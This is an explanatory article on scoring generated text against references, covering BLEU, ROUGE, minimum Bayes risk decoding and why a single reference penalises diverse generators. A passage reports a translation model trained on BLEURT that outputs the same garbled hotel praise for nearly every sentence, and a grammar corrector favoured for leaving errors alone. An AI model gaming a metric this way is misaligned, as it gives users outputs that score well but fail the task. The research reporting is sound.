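# Scoring generated text against a single reference: the penalty on diverse generators and the effect of the number of samples

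## How generated text is scored against a reference

Text generation is any task in which a computer responds to an input by writing text, such as a translation, a summary, a reply in a conversation or a piece of code. To compare systems, researchers usually check their outputs against a reference, which is an answer that a person wrote beforehand. But most inputs have more than one good answer. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an emergency operator asks what the problem is and the caller wants to report a break-in. The test set holds one reference for the operator's next line, "When was this break-in?" The replies "Is anyone hurt or injured?" and "I will send someone right away" would be just as sensible, but neither shares a word with the reference, so a score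 that counts shared words would be at or near zero for both.

*What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why good answers differ. Speakers may want different things (to learn the time of the crime, to find out about injuries, to promise help), and they may put the same thing in different words. A translator has almost no choice about what to communicate and some choice about how to word it, while speakers in open conversation are free to choose both.

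### Generators and decoding

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. A decoding method uses those probabilities to produce a text one token at a time. Giulianelli and colleagues treat the model and decoding method together as one probability distribution over whole outputs for each input. A generator here means a model plus its decoding settings, so the same model under two settings counts as two generators, which can get different scores. The settings also control diversity, which is how much the outputs for one prompt differ from one another.

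Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same text. That text is not necessarily the model's most probable output. In an invented example, a model gives "When" a 60% chance of opening the operator's reply and "Is" a 40% chance. "When" has two equally likely endings, so each full reply has a probability of 30%. "Is" is followed by "anyone hurt?" 90% of the time, so that full reply has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding chooses "When" and therefore produces a less probable reply.

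Beam search partly solves this problem by keeping several unfinished texts at once and dropping all but the most probable few at each step. If it kept two, it would find the 0.36 reply. Standard beam search is still deterministic, and Roitman (2026) points out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that even the candidates within one search tend to end up nearly alike.

Sampling brings in chance: the program draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, *T*, adjusts those probabilities first. If the model's raw score for token *v* is $z_v$, then

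$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

At *T* = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, approaching greedy decoding as *T* nears zero, and higher values spread it more evenly. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent would have 78, 20 and 2 percent at *T* = 0.5, and 47, 33 and 19 percent at *T* = 2. These changes compound over a reply. If every step had these probabilities, a twenty-token reply made up of the most likely token at each step would be about two hundred times likelier at *T* = 0.5 than at *T* = 1.

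Two further settings exclude the least likely tokens before one is drawn. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so it keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few of them. As rules of thumb, Roitman suggests greedy decoding for code and mathematics, a temperature of 0.7 for factual tasks, and 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing.

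### From exact match to learned metrics

A reference-based metric scores an output by comparing it with a reference. The simplest is exact match, which gives 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Evaluators often convert both texts to lowercase and remove punctuation before comparing them. Exact match works for answers such as names or dates but is far too strict for whole sentences.

BLEU gives partial credit. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced it for machine translation, and it spread from there to most other kinds of generated text. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and asks what share of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference. Taken literally, that share is easy to cheat: the output "when when when when" consists entirely of a word from the operator's reference and would get full marks for single words. BLEU therefore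 clips the count, so that a word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference, and this output drops from 4/4 to 1/4. A very short output could also score well by risking only a few safe words. Against that there is a brevity penalty, *BP*. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives the full formula, which in slightly different letters is

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log p_i\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

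Here $p_i$ is the clipped precision for runs of *i* words, *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the reference. *N* is normally 4, and the weights $w_i$ are normally all 1/*N*, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the precisions.

As an example with *N* = 2, let the reference be "when was this break-in" and the output "when was the break-in", each four words long. Three of the output's four words and one of its three word pairs ("when was") appear in the reference. The geometric mean of these precisions, 3/4 and 1/3, is 0.5. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty and the score is 0.5. For the shorter output "when was it", the precisions are 2/3 and 1/2, with a geometric mean of 0.58. Multiplying by the brevity penalty of 0.72 lowers the score to 0.41. The output "was anything stolen" shares the word "was" with the reference but no word pairs,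 so its word-pair precision is zero, which makes the geometric mean and the score zero.

With the usual *N* = 4, even "when was the break-in" would score zero, because no run of three words matches. BLEU is ordinarily used to score an entire test set, and it avoids this problem by adding up the matches over all the sentences before dividing. It works poorly on a single sentence, so comparing several outputs for the same prompt requires a smoothed version, in which having no matches at one length doesn't make the whole score zero.

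ROUGE, which came out of research on automatic summaries, turns the question round. *ROUGE* (2004) describes a family of measures that count the units a machine's summary shares with summaries by people. The basic one, ROUGE-N, is a recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{number of the reference's n-grams that the output matches}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference}}$$

BLEU measures how much of the output appears in the reference, and ROUGE-N measures how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-L, a common variant, is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* (2018) illustrates this with the output "the boy went home" and the reference "the boy will go home", where the longest such sequence is "the boy home". This sequence contains three of the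 output's four words, for a precision of 0.75, and three of the reference's five, for a recall of 0.6. When precision and recall are weighted equally, ROUGE-L is their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here.

Later metrics penalize differences in wording less. METEOR counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to predict human ratings.

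In the emergency operator example, a better measure of similarity should help with "What time did the burglary happen?", which means roughly what the reference means. It helps much less with "Is anyone hurt or injured?", which is also valid but means something else. The problem of good answers that differ in meaning, not just in wording, therefore largely remains. The older word-counting metrics are also still in use. *MemPrivacy* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, reports BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L for its generated answers, along with a measure of task accuracy.

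### One reference, several references, or a checker

BLEU's lead author believed that a translation could be right in more than one way. Papineni (2002) argued in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that if there were only one right answer, the word error rate from speech recognition would be enough. That rate is roughly the number of words one must change to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length. BLEU was meant to use several references at once, but early tests often had only one. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) scored translations from Arabic against a single reference and found a correlation of 0.98 with human judgments.

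That number is striking for such a crude method, but it comes from five "systems", two of which were human translators, and even a crude method can rank people above the machine translation of 2002. Statistics also help explain the number, because bad luck with wording averages out over a large test set, provided that every system has about the same amount of it.

Some test sets supply several references. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) uses several such sets, including a Chinese–English translation set with four references per sentence, the image-caption set COCO with five per picture, and a video-caption set with up to 41 per clip. Gupta and colleagues paid crowd workers to write four more replies for each of 6,740 points in a collection of everyday dialogues, and these added references brought automatic scores closer to human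 ratings.

When there are several references, the score depends on how they are combined. Gupta and colleagues compare the output with each reference separately and keep the highest score. CIDEr, a metric for image captions, averages over the references, so an output that perfectly matches one of five very different captions still gets a low score. BLEU pools the references. It counts an n-gram if it occurs in any of them, and it bases the brevity penalty on the reference closest in length to the output. Papineni writes that high-scoring translations tend to "fluently splice reference translation snippets together".

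In the break-in example, the score depends heavily on how multiple references are combined. Under BLEU up to word pairs, the output "Is anyone hurt?" gets 0 against the original reference. With the other replies that Gupta and colleagues list added to the reference set, keeping the best of the separate scores gives 0.51, because the closest reference, "Is anyone hurt or injured?", is two words longer than the output. Pooling the references gives a perfect 1, because "Was anything stolen?" is also three words long, so there is no brevity penalty.

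A checker is a test that accepts or rejects an output without measuring how closely it resembles a reference text. For code, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known ones. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that loops through the list will pass, and so will one that sorts the list and takes the last item. For an arithmetic problem, the checker compares the final number with the correct one, so any line of reasoning that arrives at that number will pass. This is exact match with the number as the reference, but it is harmless here because no other number is valid.

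Checkers also make mistakes. Incomplete tests let some wrong programs through, and a crude comparison may reject "1/2" where it expects "0.5". But when checkers work, they don't penalise a valid answer for differing from someone else's. They exist only for tasks where a machine can recognise success, which excludes tasks such as replying well to a frightened caller.

### Counting references and counting samples

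For a given prompt, the test set holds *m* references, or acceptable answers, and the evaluator draws *n* samples, or outputs, from the generator. (This *n* is unrelated to the one in "n-gram".) The standard test uses one reference and one sample, and its score is *d*(*y*, *r*), where *d* is any of the metrics above, *y* is the output and *r* is the reference.

Raising *m* enlarges the target. It takes human work, and it changes which outputs count as good for every generator in the comparison.

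Raising *n*, the number of outputs sampled, takes only computing time, and its effect depends on how the evaluator combines the scores. Averaging them gives a steadier estimate of the score one output would get, without changing its expected value. Keeping only the best score measures a different quantity, which can rise but never falls as samples are added. If a checker marks each output as pass or fail, the best score shows whether any attempt passed, which is the idea behind pass@k.

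Both numbers can be large at once. To see how well a set of outputs covers the range of good replies, Gupta and colleagues use a recall score that takes each reference in turn, finds the output closest to it, and averages the results:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{1 \le i \le n} d(y_i, r_j)$$

This is the average similarity of one output to all the references when *n* = 1, and the highest similarity of any of the *n* outputs to the single reference when *m* = 1. In the second case, a generator that samples at a high temperature has *n* different chances to come close to the reference. Greedy decoding produces the same text every time, so generating more outputs doesn't raise its score.

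## Why one reference favours the most typical output

In the standard test, with one output and one reference per prompt, always producing the same text is an advantage. A small version of the break-in call shows why. Suppose there are only three good replies and, to use invented percentages, 50% of operators would ask "When was this break-in?", 30% would ask "Is anyone hurt or injured?" and 20% would say "I will send someone right away." One of these operators writes the reference, so the three replies have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the reference.

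### The arithmetic of a single match

Let $h_i$ be the probability that the reference is reply *i*, and $g_i$ the probability that the generator outputs reply *i*. The generator has no access to the reference, so the chance that both are reply *i* is $g_i h_i$. Under exact match, the expected score is the sum of these chances:

$$E[\text{score}] = \sum_i g_i h_i$$

This is an average of the *h*'s, weighted by the *g*'s. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a generator scores highest by putting all its probability on the reply that people give most often. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) has a short proof of the same fact for a training reward: if an objective is linear in the output probabilities, a generator that always gives one output can maximise it.

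Three generators show the effect.

| Generator | Probabilities of the three replies | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Faithful | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 |
| Even | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.33 |

All three give a valid reply every time. Faithful gives each reply exactly as often as people do, so its score, $\sum_i h_i^2$, is the probability that two operators would give the same reply. A human operator would therefore also average 0.38 and score lower than Fixed.

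The gap between Fixed and Faithful is

$$h_{\max} - \sum_i h_i^2 = \sum_i h_i\,(h_{\max} - h_i)$$

Each time Faithful gives a less common reply, its expected score drops by the difference between that reply's probability and the top one's. The loss is 0.2 on 30% of occasions and 0.3 on another 20%, for an average loss of 0.12. If operators used the three replies equally often, there would be no gap, and any generator that gave only valid replies would score 1/3.

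Strictly speaking, the penalty is for untypical outputs rather than for diversity itself. A generator that always output a promise to send someone would have no diversity, yet it would score 0.20, well below Even. But a generator that varies its outputs must sometimes give one other than the most common, so diversity lowers the score whenever one answer is more common than the rest.

Faithful can recover the lost points by lowering its sampling temperature, without learning anything. If the temperature acted on whole replies, setting it to 0.5 would change the probabilities to 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 percent and raise the score to 0.42. As the temperature approached zero, the score would approach 0.50.

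The same calculation applies when each question has only one right answer but the model can't tell which answer goes with which question. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) considers a group of problems that look alike to a model, where the answer is B for 30% of them and A for the rest. Always answering A is right 70% of the time, while sampling A and B in their true proportions is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The paper nonetheless recommends training a model towards the true proportions, which a proper scoring rule rewards. Such a model can still produce B, and when it has to give one answer, a majority vote over its samples gives A, which is right 70% of the time.

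### When near misses earn credit

Most metrics give partial credit. Under a metric *d*, the average score of an output *y* over all the references a person might have written is

$$u(y) = \sum_j h_j\, d(y, r_j)$$

and a generator's expected score is the average of *u* over its outputs. It is still best to produce one output all the time, but now that output is the one closest on average to everything people might say. It doesn't have to be something people often say, or say at all.

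Suppose that any two different replies from the operator have a similarity of 0.2. Fixed then scores 0.60, Faithful 0.50 and Even 0.47, so the gaps are smaller than before but the order is the same. Now suppose that a vaguer reply, such as "Tell me more about the break-in", has a similarity of 0.65 to each of the operator's three replies. A generator that always gave this reply would average 0.65, higher than Fixed, Faithful or Even, although it would never match a reference.

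*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) illustrates this with numbers in place of sentences. The possible answers form two separate clusters on a line. If the score falls with the square of the distance to the reference, the best single guess is the overall mean, which lies between the clusters, where there are hardly any answers. If only close guesses earn much credit, the best guess moves to the peak of the larger cluster. Whether a bland compromise scores best therefore depends on how much credit the metric gives to roughly correct outputs.

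In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used this idea to explain why their dialogue model got higher automatic scores than people. They scored one human reply to each prompt against five others, and the model's BLEU with beam search was nearly twice that of the human replies. Using the same break-in call as an example, they suggested that a well-trained model's reply lies near the "geometric center" of all possible replies, while any one person's reply is off to one side. They considered this explanation probable but didn't test it, though it is what the formula predicts.

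Stock phrases can gain in the same way. If there are fifty equally likely good replies with no words in common, a specific reply matches the reference one time in fifty and averages 0.02. A stock phrase that scores only 0.05 against each of them, for a shared "I" or "the", has a higher average. Gupta and colleagues warn that single-reference scores may favour generic replies such as "I don't know" for this reason.

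Dialogue models of that period already tended towards such phrases. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) attributes this tendency to the training data. When someone suggests adding *Metropolis* to a list of films, one person might praise it and another might ask whether it comes from a book. These replies share little except frequent words, whereas two French translations of the same message are nearly identical. A model trained on such replies therefore learns to favour frequent words.

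A faulty metric can take this to an extreme. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained an English–German translation model to maximise its BLEURT score. The model began to translate all kinds of sentences into the same garbled German praise for a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT gave that text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Two nearly identical versions of it made up more than a third of the model's test translations. The paper attributes the failure partly to the many hotel reviews in the training data. That is a different cause from the variety of good answers, although the search for one output that scores well against everything exposed the failure.

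### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Some decoding methods look for the most typical output on purpose. The best known is minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, where "risk" means expected error. Ideally it would choose the output with the highest *u*(*y*), averaged over the references people might write. Nobody knows those probabilities, so, as *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) explains, MBR uses the model's own probabilities instead. In practice, the program draws a set of outputs $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the model, treats each in turn as if it were the reference, and keeps the output with the highest average similarity to the set:

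$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_k\}}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(y, y_j)$$

If the model were perfectly faithful and *k* were large, this average would be the output's expected score on a single-reference test. Under exact match, the procedure picks the most common sample. With ten samples from Faithful and ties broken at random, it would pick the question about time in about 71% of runs, raising the expected score from 0.38 to 0.44. With a hundred samples it would nearly always pick that question, so Faithful with MBR would behave almost like Fixed and score just under 0.50. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that self-consistency, which samples several solutions to a problem and returns the most frequent final answer, is MBR of this kind.

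The lowest-risk answer need not be one the model generated. For answers with a suitable structure, *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) computes it directly. For example, if half of a model's estimates of a quantity were 10 and half were 20, an answer of 15 would have the lowest average squared error.

With whole sentences, the most typical output can be very different from the most probable one. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 translations per sentence from several models. On text like the training data, the distinct translations in these samples covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability, depending on the language pair. The most probable translation had so little probability that they call it essentially arbitrary, and in many cases it is an empty string, as earlier work had found. Random samples resembled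 human translations in length and word use more closely than beam search outputs did. Even so, they didn't expect a single sample to be a better translation, and they proposed using the samples for MBR.

MBR often improves the text as well as the score, because a bad output tends to resemble few of the others. But some of the gain in score doesn't reflect better text. Bertsch and colleagues report that MBR improves scores most on the metric it uses to compare outputs, and that it reproduces that metric's faults. With BLEU it favours short sentences, and with COMET it makes more mistakes in names and numbers. They also cite a study in which people didn't prefer the MBR setting with the highest metric score.

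MBR, too, can favour a compromise between different types of reply. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli asked a model to help a customer whose router kept failing by giving either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR chose a candidate that mixed the two. In a larger test, they used sets of replies of several types, such as questions, statements and offers. MBR's choice from the whole set matched its choice from the replies of the same type only 36% of the time with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT. Changing the similarity measure to account for such groupings raised the model's win rate on one benchmark of instructions by up to 13.7 percentage points. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a compromise can still be right, for instance when the honest answer is that it could be either of two things.

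### Why more prompts do not help

Evaluators who distrust a score usually enlarge the test set. This reduces the role of luck, but Fixed's lead over Faithful isn't due to luck, so a larger test set only makes them surer that Fixed is better. If every prompt worked like the break-in call, Faithful would come out ahead about one time in eight on a test of 25 prompts, about one time in fifty on a test of 100, and practically never on a test of 1,000.

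Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, give a general version of this argument. They imagine a perfect system that corrects each sentence as a randomly chosen person would, and work out how far its exact-match accuracy falls short of 1. The shortfall depends on the number of references per sentence but not on the number of sentences.

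The formula doesn't apply exactly to BLEU, which adds up matches over the whole test set, but typical wording still produces more matches.

Real comparisons also show that luck is the smaller problem. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured how often metrics pick the wrong one of two systems and estimated how much of that error an unlimited test set would remove. For 1,324 pairs of translation systems, BLEU was wrong 14.1% of the time, and 12.7 of those percentage points were bias, the error that would remain however large the test set. For 136 pairs of summarisation systems, ROUGE was wrong 29.6% of the time, and nearly all of that error was bias. Bias here includes every way a metric disagrees with human raters, so these figures don't show how much of it comes from the variety of good answers.

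### Three reasons for a low score

We can't tell from a zero score alone why an output received it. The output may be an ordinary reply that differs from the reference, as when the generator asks about injuries and the reference asks about the time. This also happens to Fixed on half of all prompts. The output may instead be a valid reply that few people would give, which will score badly against almost any reference, or it may be a bad reply.

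Many valid answers are unusual. Choshen and Abend had crowd workers correct 52 short ungrammatical sentences and estimated that an average sentence has more than 1,300 different corrections. Only one or two of these had a probability of 10% or more, while those below 0.1% together made up a quarter of all the corrections people would give. Annotators judged even the rarest corrections valid 78% of the time. Still, people don't always like unusual answers. In the DialoGPT study, judges sometimes preferred a version of the model to the human replies, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the human replies were too idiosyncratic or relied on internet jokes the judges didn't know.

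Diverse generators also produce more bad outputs, which should lower their scores. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that translation models spread their probability over too many sentences, which makes random samples poor overall. Some of the uncertainty came from errors in the training data, where 1.1% to 2.0% of the supposed translations were mostly copies of the original sentence. A real model at temperature 1 is therefore a flawed copy of Faithful, and when its sampled translations get a lower BLEU score than beam search, one can't attribute the whole difference to valid variety.

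Under exact match, it helps to split the score in two:

$$\text{score} = v \times c$$

Here *v* is the share of outputs that are valid and *c* is the chance that a valid output matches the reference. Faithful has *v* = 1 and *c* = 0.38, so it scores 0.38. A generator that asks about the time on 80% of calls and produces gibberish on the rest has *v* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5. It scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which is higher than Faithful's score despite the gibberish.

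Choshen and Abend show how scoring against incomplete references can train a system to leave errors uncorrected. Suppose a grammar corrector estimates an 80% chance that a phrase is wrong and has a 70% chance of producing a valid correction, but the references contain only a quarter of the valid corrections, weighted by how often people make them. Correcting the phrase earns credit with probability 0.7 × 0.25, or 17.5%. Leaving it alone earns credit 20% of the time, so the system scores better by leaving the probable error uncorrected.

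To find the bad outputs, a person can correct the output itself, changing only what is wrong, and use the result as the reference. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) cites earlier work arguing that every mismatch then indicates an error, whereas a mismatch with an ordinary reference is often only a difference in wording. However, every system in the comparison needs its own set of corrections.

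### When one reference is enough

Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that BLEU penalises a system that writes "East Asian economy" when all the references have "economy of East Asia". They argued that the effect should cancel out in comparisons between systems, because the metric treats all systems alike and the references come from translators with different styles. To check, they picked one of four references at random for each of 40 news stories, and their five systems ranked in the same order as with all four.

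This defence works when the generators have the same *c*, because the one with more valid outputs then gets the higher score, however low both scores are. Generators have the same *c* when a prompt has only one valid answer, since *c* is then 1 for all of them. They also have the same *c* when they are equally typical, which may be roughly true of translation systems of similar design that all use beam search. The defence suits translation better than conversation, but *One Reference or Many?* (2026) notes that even in translation a single reference leaves most valid outputs unobserved.

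For such comparisons, a large test set with one reference per sentence can be a sensible choice. Zouhar and Bojar cite a 2013 finding that 3,000 sentences with one reference each can be about as useful as 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven. Wei and Jia report that a biased but low-variance metric can pick the better of two translation systems more reliably than human raters when there are few ratings or the systems are close in quality.

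The defence fails when one system is unlike the rest. In *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn examined seven entries in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation. Six were fully automatic and built in much the same way, and most of these were tuned using BLEU. For the seventh, English speakers chose among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. Human judges ranked it first, but it came sixth by BLEU score. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much of the meaning each entry conveyed, and for 87% when the edited entry was excluded. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems with similar strategies, but not for comparing very different ones.

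Changing a model's temperature changes how typical its outputs are, so *c* differs between two temperatures even if every output at both is valid. Comparing a model with itself at two temperatures is therefore not safe, although that rule would allow it because the two systems are so similar.

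## How large the penalty is and what more references repair

References come from people, so a second person's answer is the closest available substitute for a faithful generator's output. Scoring people against one another shows roughly how such a generator would score on a single-reference test. In 2018, Ott and colleagues did this for translation, collecting translations of 500 sentences from ten different translators into French and doing the same for German. On the usual 0 to 100 BLEU scale, one translator scored 44.8 against another in French and 34.0 in German. Competent translators lost more than half the marks because they worded things differently.

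A model's score can drop in the same way. One of the English sentences is a question about whether an election should be decided two months after voting stopped. The French reference begins "Cette élection devrait-elle", while one group of the model's samples begins "Ce choix devrait-il". "Choix" (choice) is masculine and "élection" is feminine, so "cette" and "elle" become "ce" and "il", and few sequences of words match the reference. Ott and colleagues considered the translation valid, but its BLEU was low.

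The human scores also make the systems' scores easier to interpret. With beam search, the model scored 41.6 in French against the official reference, not far below the translators' 44.8. Three professional translators liked its output about as much as the reference, preferring the model 46.4% of the time and the reference 42.0%. In German, the model scored only 24.8, and the professionals preferred the reference 80% of the time.

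### What ten references should do, and what they did

More references should reduce the penalty, but not evenly. Suppose that *m* operators each write a reference for the break-in call and that matching any of them earns full credit. Reply *i* then matches at least one reference with probability $1-(1-h_i)^m$, so the expected score is

$$E[\text{score}] = \sum_i g_i\left(1-(1-h_i)^m\right)$$

For the generators Fixed and Faithful from the previous section, this gives:

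| References | Fixed | Faithful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The second reference widens the gap, because the common question about the time gains more from it than the rarer replies do. After that the gap shrinks, and with ten references it is nearly gone. But this example has only three good replies. If one person in a thousand would give a certain answer, ten references have about a 1% chance of including it. Answers at least that rare made up a quarter of the grammar corrections that Choshen and Abend studied.

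The ten reference translations per sentence allow a rough check on real text. Ott and colleagues drew 200 random French translations of each sentence from the model and kept the most probable one. It scored 36.9 BLEU against one reference, compared with 41.6 for beam search, and 72.8 against ten references, compared with 81.5. The sampled translation got about 89% of beam search's score in both cases. BLEU gives credit for partial matches, so these figures can't be expected to match the table above. But if the sampled translation had scored lower only because it was validly different, ten references should have raised that percentage.

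Typical samples did much worse. When Ott and colleagues compared each of the 200 samples with the closest human translation, the average BLEU score was 39.1, against 65.7 for the five translations from beam search. The samples also varied more than human translations do. In French, two random samples scored 28.6 against each other, while two human translations scored 44.5. So part of the BLEU penalty on sampling is fair, because some samples are bad translations.

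The samples did cover more of the human range. When each output is matched to the closest of the ten human translations, the 200 samples match 7.4 of the ten at least once, and 200 beam search outputs match 5.0. But bad outputs count too, because even gibberish has a closest translation, so a generator can raise its count just by varying its outputs widely.

### People and models on the same references

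Separating diversity from poor quality requires text that is both diverse and good, and human translations are the obvious candidate. In *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation*, Shen, Ott and colleagues (2019) scored each human translation against the others of the same sentence. This left nine references per sentence for German and French and two for a Chinese–English set. They then generated as many model outputs per sentence as there were human translations and scored them against the same groups of references.

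They measured diversity with pairwise BLEU, which scores every pair of outputs for the same sentence by treating one as the reference for the other. A higher value means the outputs are more alike. In each table cell, the first number is BLEU against the human references and the second is pairwise BLEU.

| Generator | English–German | English–French | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.6 / 35.5 | 76.9 / 46.5 | 38.0 / 25.3 |
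| Beam search | 69.9 / 73.0 | 79.8 / 77.1 | 33.9 / 83.4 |
| Mixture model | 63.8 / 50.2 | 74.6 / 64.0 | 31.9 / 51.6 |
| Diverse beam search | 60.0 / 53.7 | 72.5 / 64.9 | 31.6 / 66.5 |
| Plain sampling | 37.8 / 24.1 | 46.5 / 32.0 | 19.5 / 48.2 |

With nine references, beam search ties with people in German, although its outputs resemble one another twice as closely as the human translations do. In French, also with nine references, it beats people by 2.9 points. Typical wording can therefore still have an advantage with far more references than most test sets have.

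The German tie may overstate the quality of the model's translations. In the earlier study, professionals preferred the reference to a model's translation four times out of five. Shen and colleagues used a newer model, so the quality gap may have shrunk. But we would also expect a tie if the model's translations were still somewhat worse and made up for it by being more typical.

Human translations outscore the model's in Chinese–English, 38.0 to 33.9. This seems odd given the argument about typical outputs, because the human translations differ most from one another in this language pair and there are only two references to match. Most likely, the model made more real mistakes in this harder pair, and these lowered its score more than its typical wording raised it, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

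The comparison between people and plain sampling is clearer. In German both are diverse, yet people score 69.6 BLEU and sampling 37.8. Sampling is more diverse, but that can hardly explain a gap of 32 points, most of which must come from bad translations. When Shen and colleagues restricted the sampler to the two most likely tokens at each step, its BLEU rose to 60.0, closing much of the gap. Its pairwise BLEU rose to 47.8, still far below that of beam search.

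The mixture model is their own attempt to get diverse outputs without bad ones. It is one model with several settings, each of which develops different tendencies during training. In the Chinese–English version, one setting tended to use the past tense and another the present, where the Chinese often doesn't specify which. The mixture model beat diverse beam search, which discourages reusing words from earlier outputs, on both measures in all three language pairs. In German, it scored about six BLEU points lower than ordinary beam search. Some of that gap may come from worse translation and some from the penalty, but BLEU can't separate the two.

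### A wrong caption with the same score

BLEU works poorly here because word overlap is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Describing like Humans* (Wang and Chan, 2019) shows this with image captions. The reference was "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field". The caption "some guys are playing football on a grassy ground" means nearly the same, while "a group of people are watching TV" is plainly wrong. Both got a BLEU of 0.317 because each shares one run of five words with the reference.

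These figures match the BLEU formula with the output and the reference swapped. The usual calculation gives the football caption 0.32 and the television caption 0.30, which is hardly better.

Two other metrics scored the wrong caption, about television, higher than the football caption. ROUGE gave them 0.55 and 0.49, and SPICE, which breaks captions down into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, gave them 0.43 and 0.13. CIDEr correctly ranked the football caption higher, with 0.44 against 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives more weight to words that are rare across the whole collection, so "a group of people" adds little to the score.

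CIDEr still favours typical captions. Wang and Chan had various models produce ten captions for each of 5,000 images. Models trained to maximise CIDEr used a far smaller vocabulary than the same models trained to imitate human captions, and one of them gave almost the same caption every time, even with random sampling. People used a wider range of words in 25,000 captions than any of the models compared did in 50,000. Yet the best captioning models of the time already scored higher than people on BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr.

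### Conversation, where one reference does worst

Speakers in conversation have more freedom than translators, so a single reference should do more damage there. A test by Gupta and colleagues supports this. They scored human replies and those of four dialogue models, first against the one original reference and then with the crowd workers' replies added as references. The scores below are BLEU on single words and word pairs, from 0 to 1.

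| Source of the reply | One reference | Several references |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Encoder (picks a reply from the training data) | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.052 | 0.098 |
| HRED | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| CVAE | 0.066 | 0.103 |
| People | 0.051 | 0.164 |

With one reference, people rank fourth out of five, clearly below HRED and CVAE and slightly below Seq2Seq. With several references, they rank first by a wide margin. Their score more than triples, while the models' scores rise by 57% to 88%.

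Part of that jump may come from shared authorship. One crowd worker wrote all four extra replies to a given conversation, and Gupta and colleagues took the "human" reply from this same set. The same person could therefore have written both the reply and several of its references, which would give people an advantage that no model had. The workers were told to make their replies diverse, which should limit the effect.

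Gupta and colleagues conclude that people consistently score higher than the models when several references are used, but their results contain exceptions. On two metrics that compare word embeddings, Seq2Seq still scores slightly higher than people with the larger reference set (0.619 to 0.613 on one, 0.765 to 0.756 on the other).

Extra references can correct a low score for a good reply, as in one restaurant exchange. A customer asks for the check, and a model replies that it will grab it and be right back. Human raters gave this reply the top mark of 5, but it scored 0.03 against the original reference because there the waiter asks how everything was. The score rose to 0.33 with the added references, which include "i'll be right back with it".

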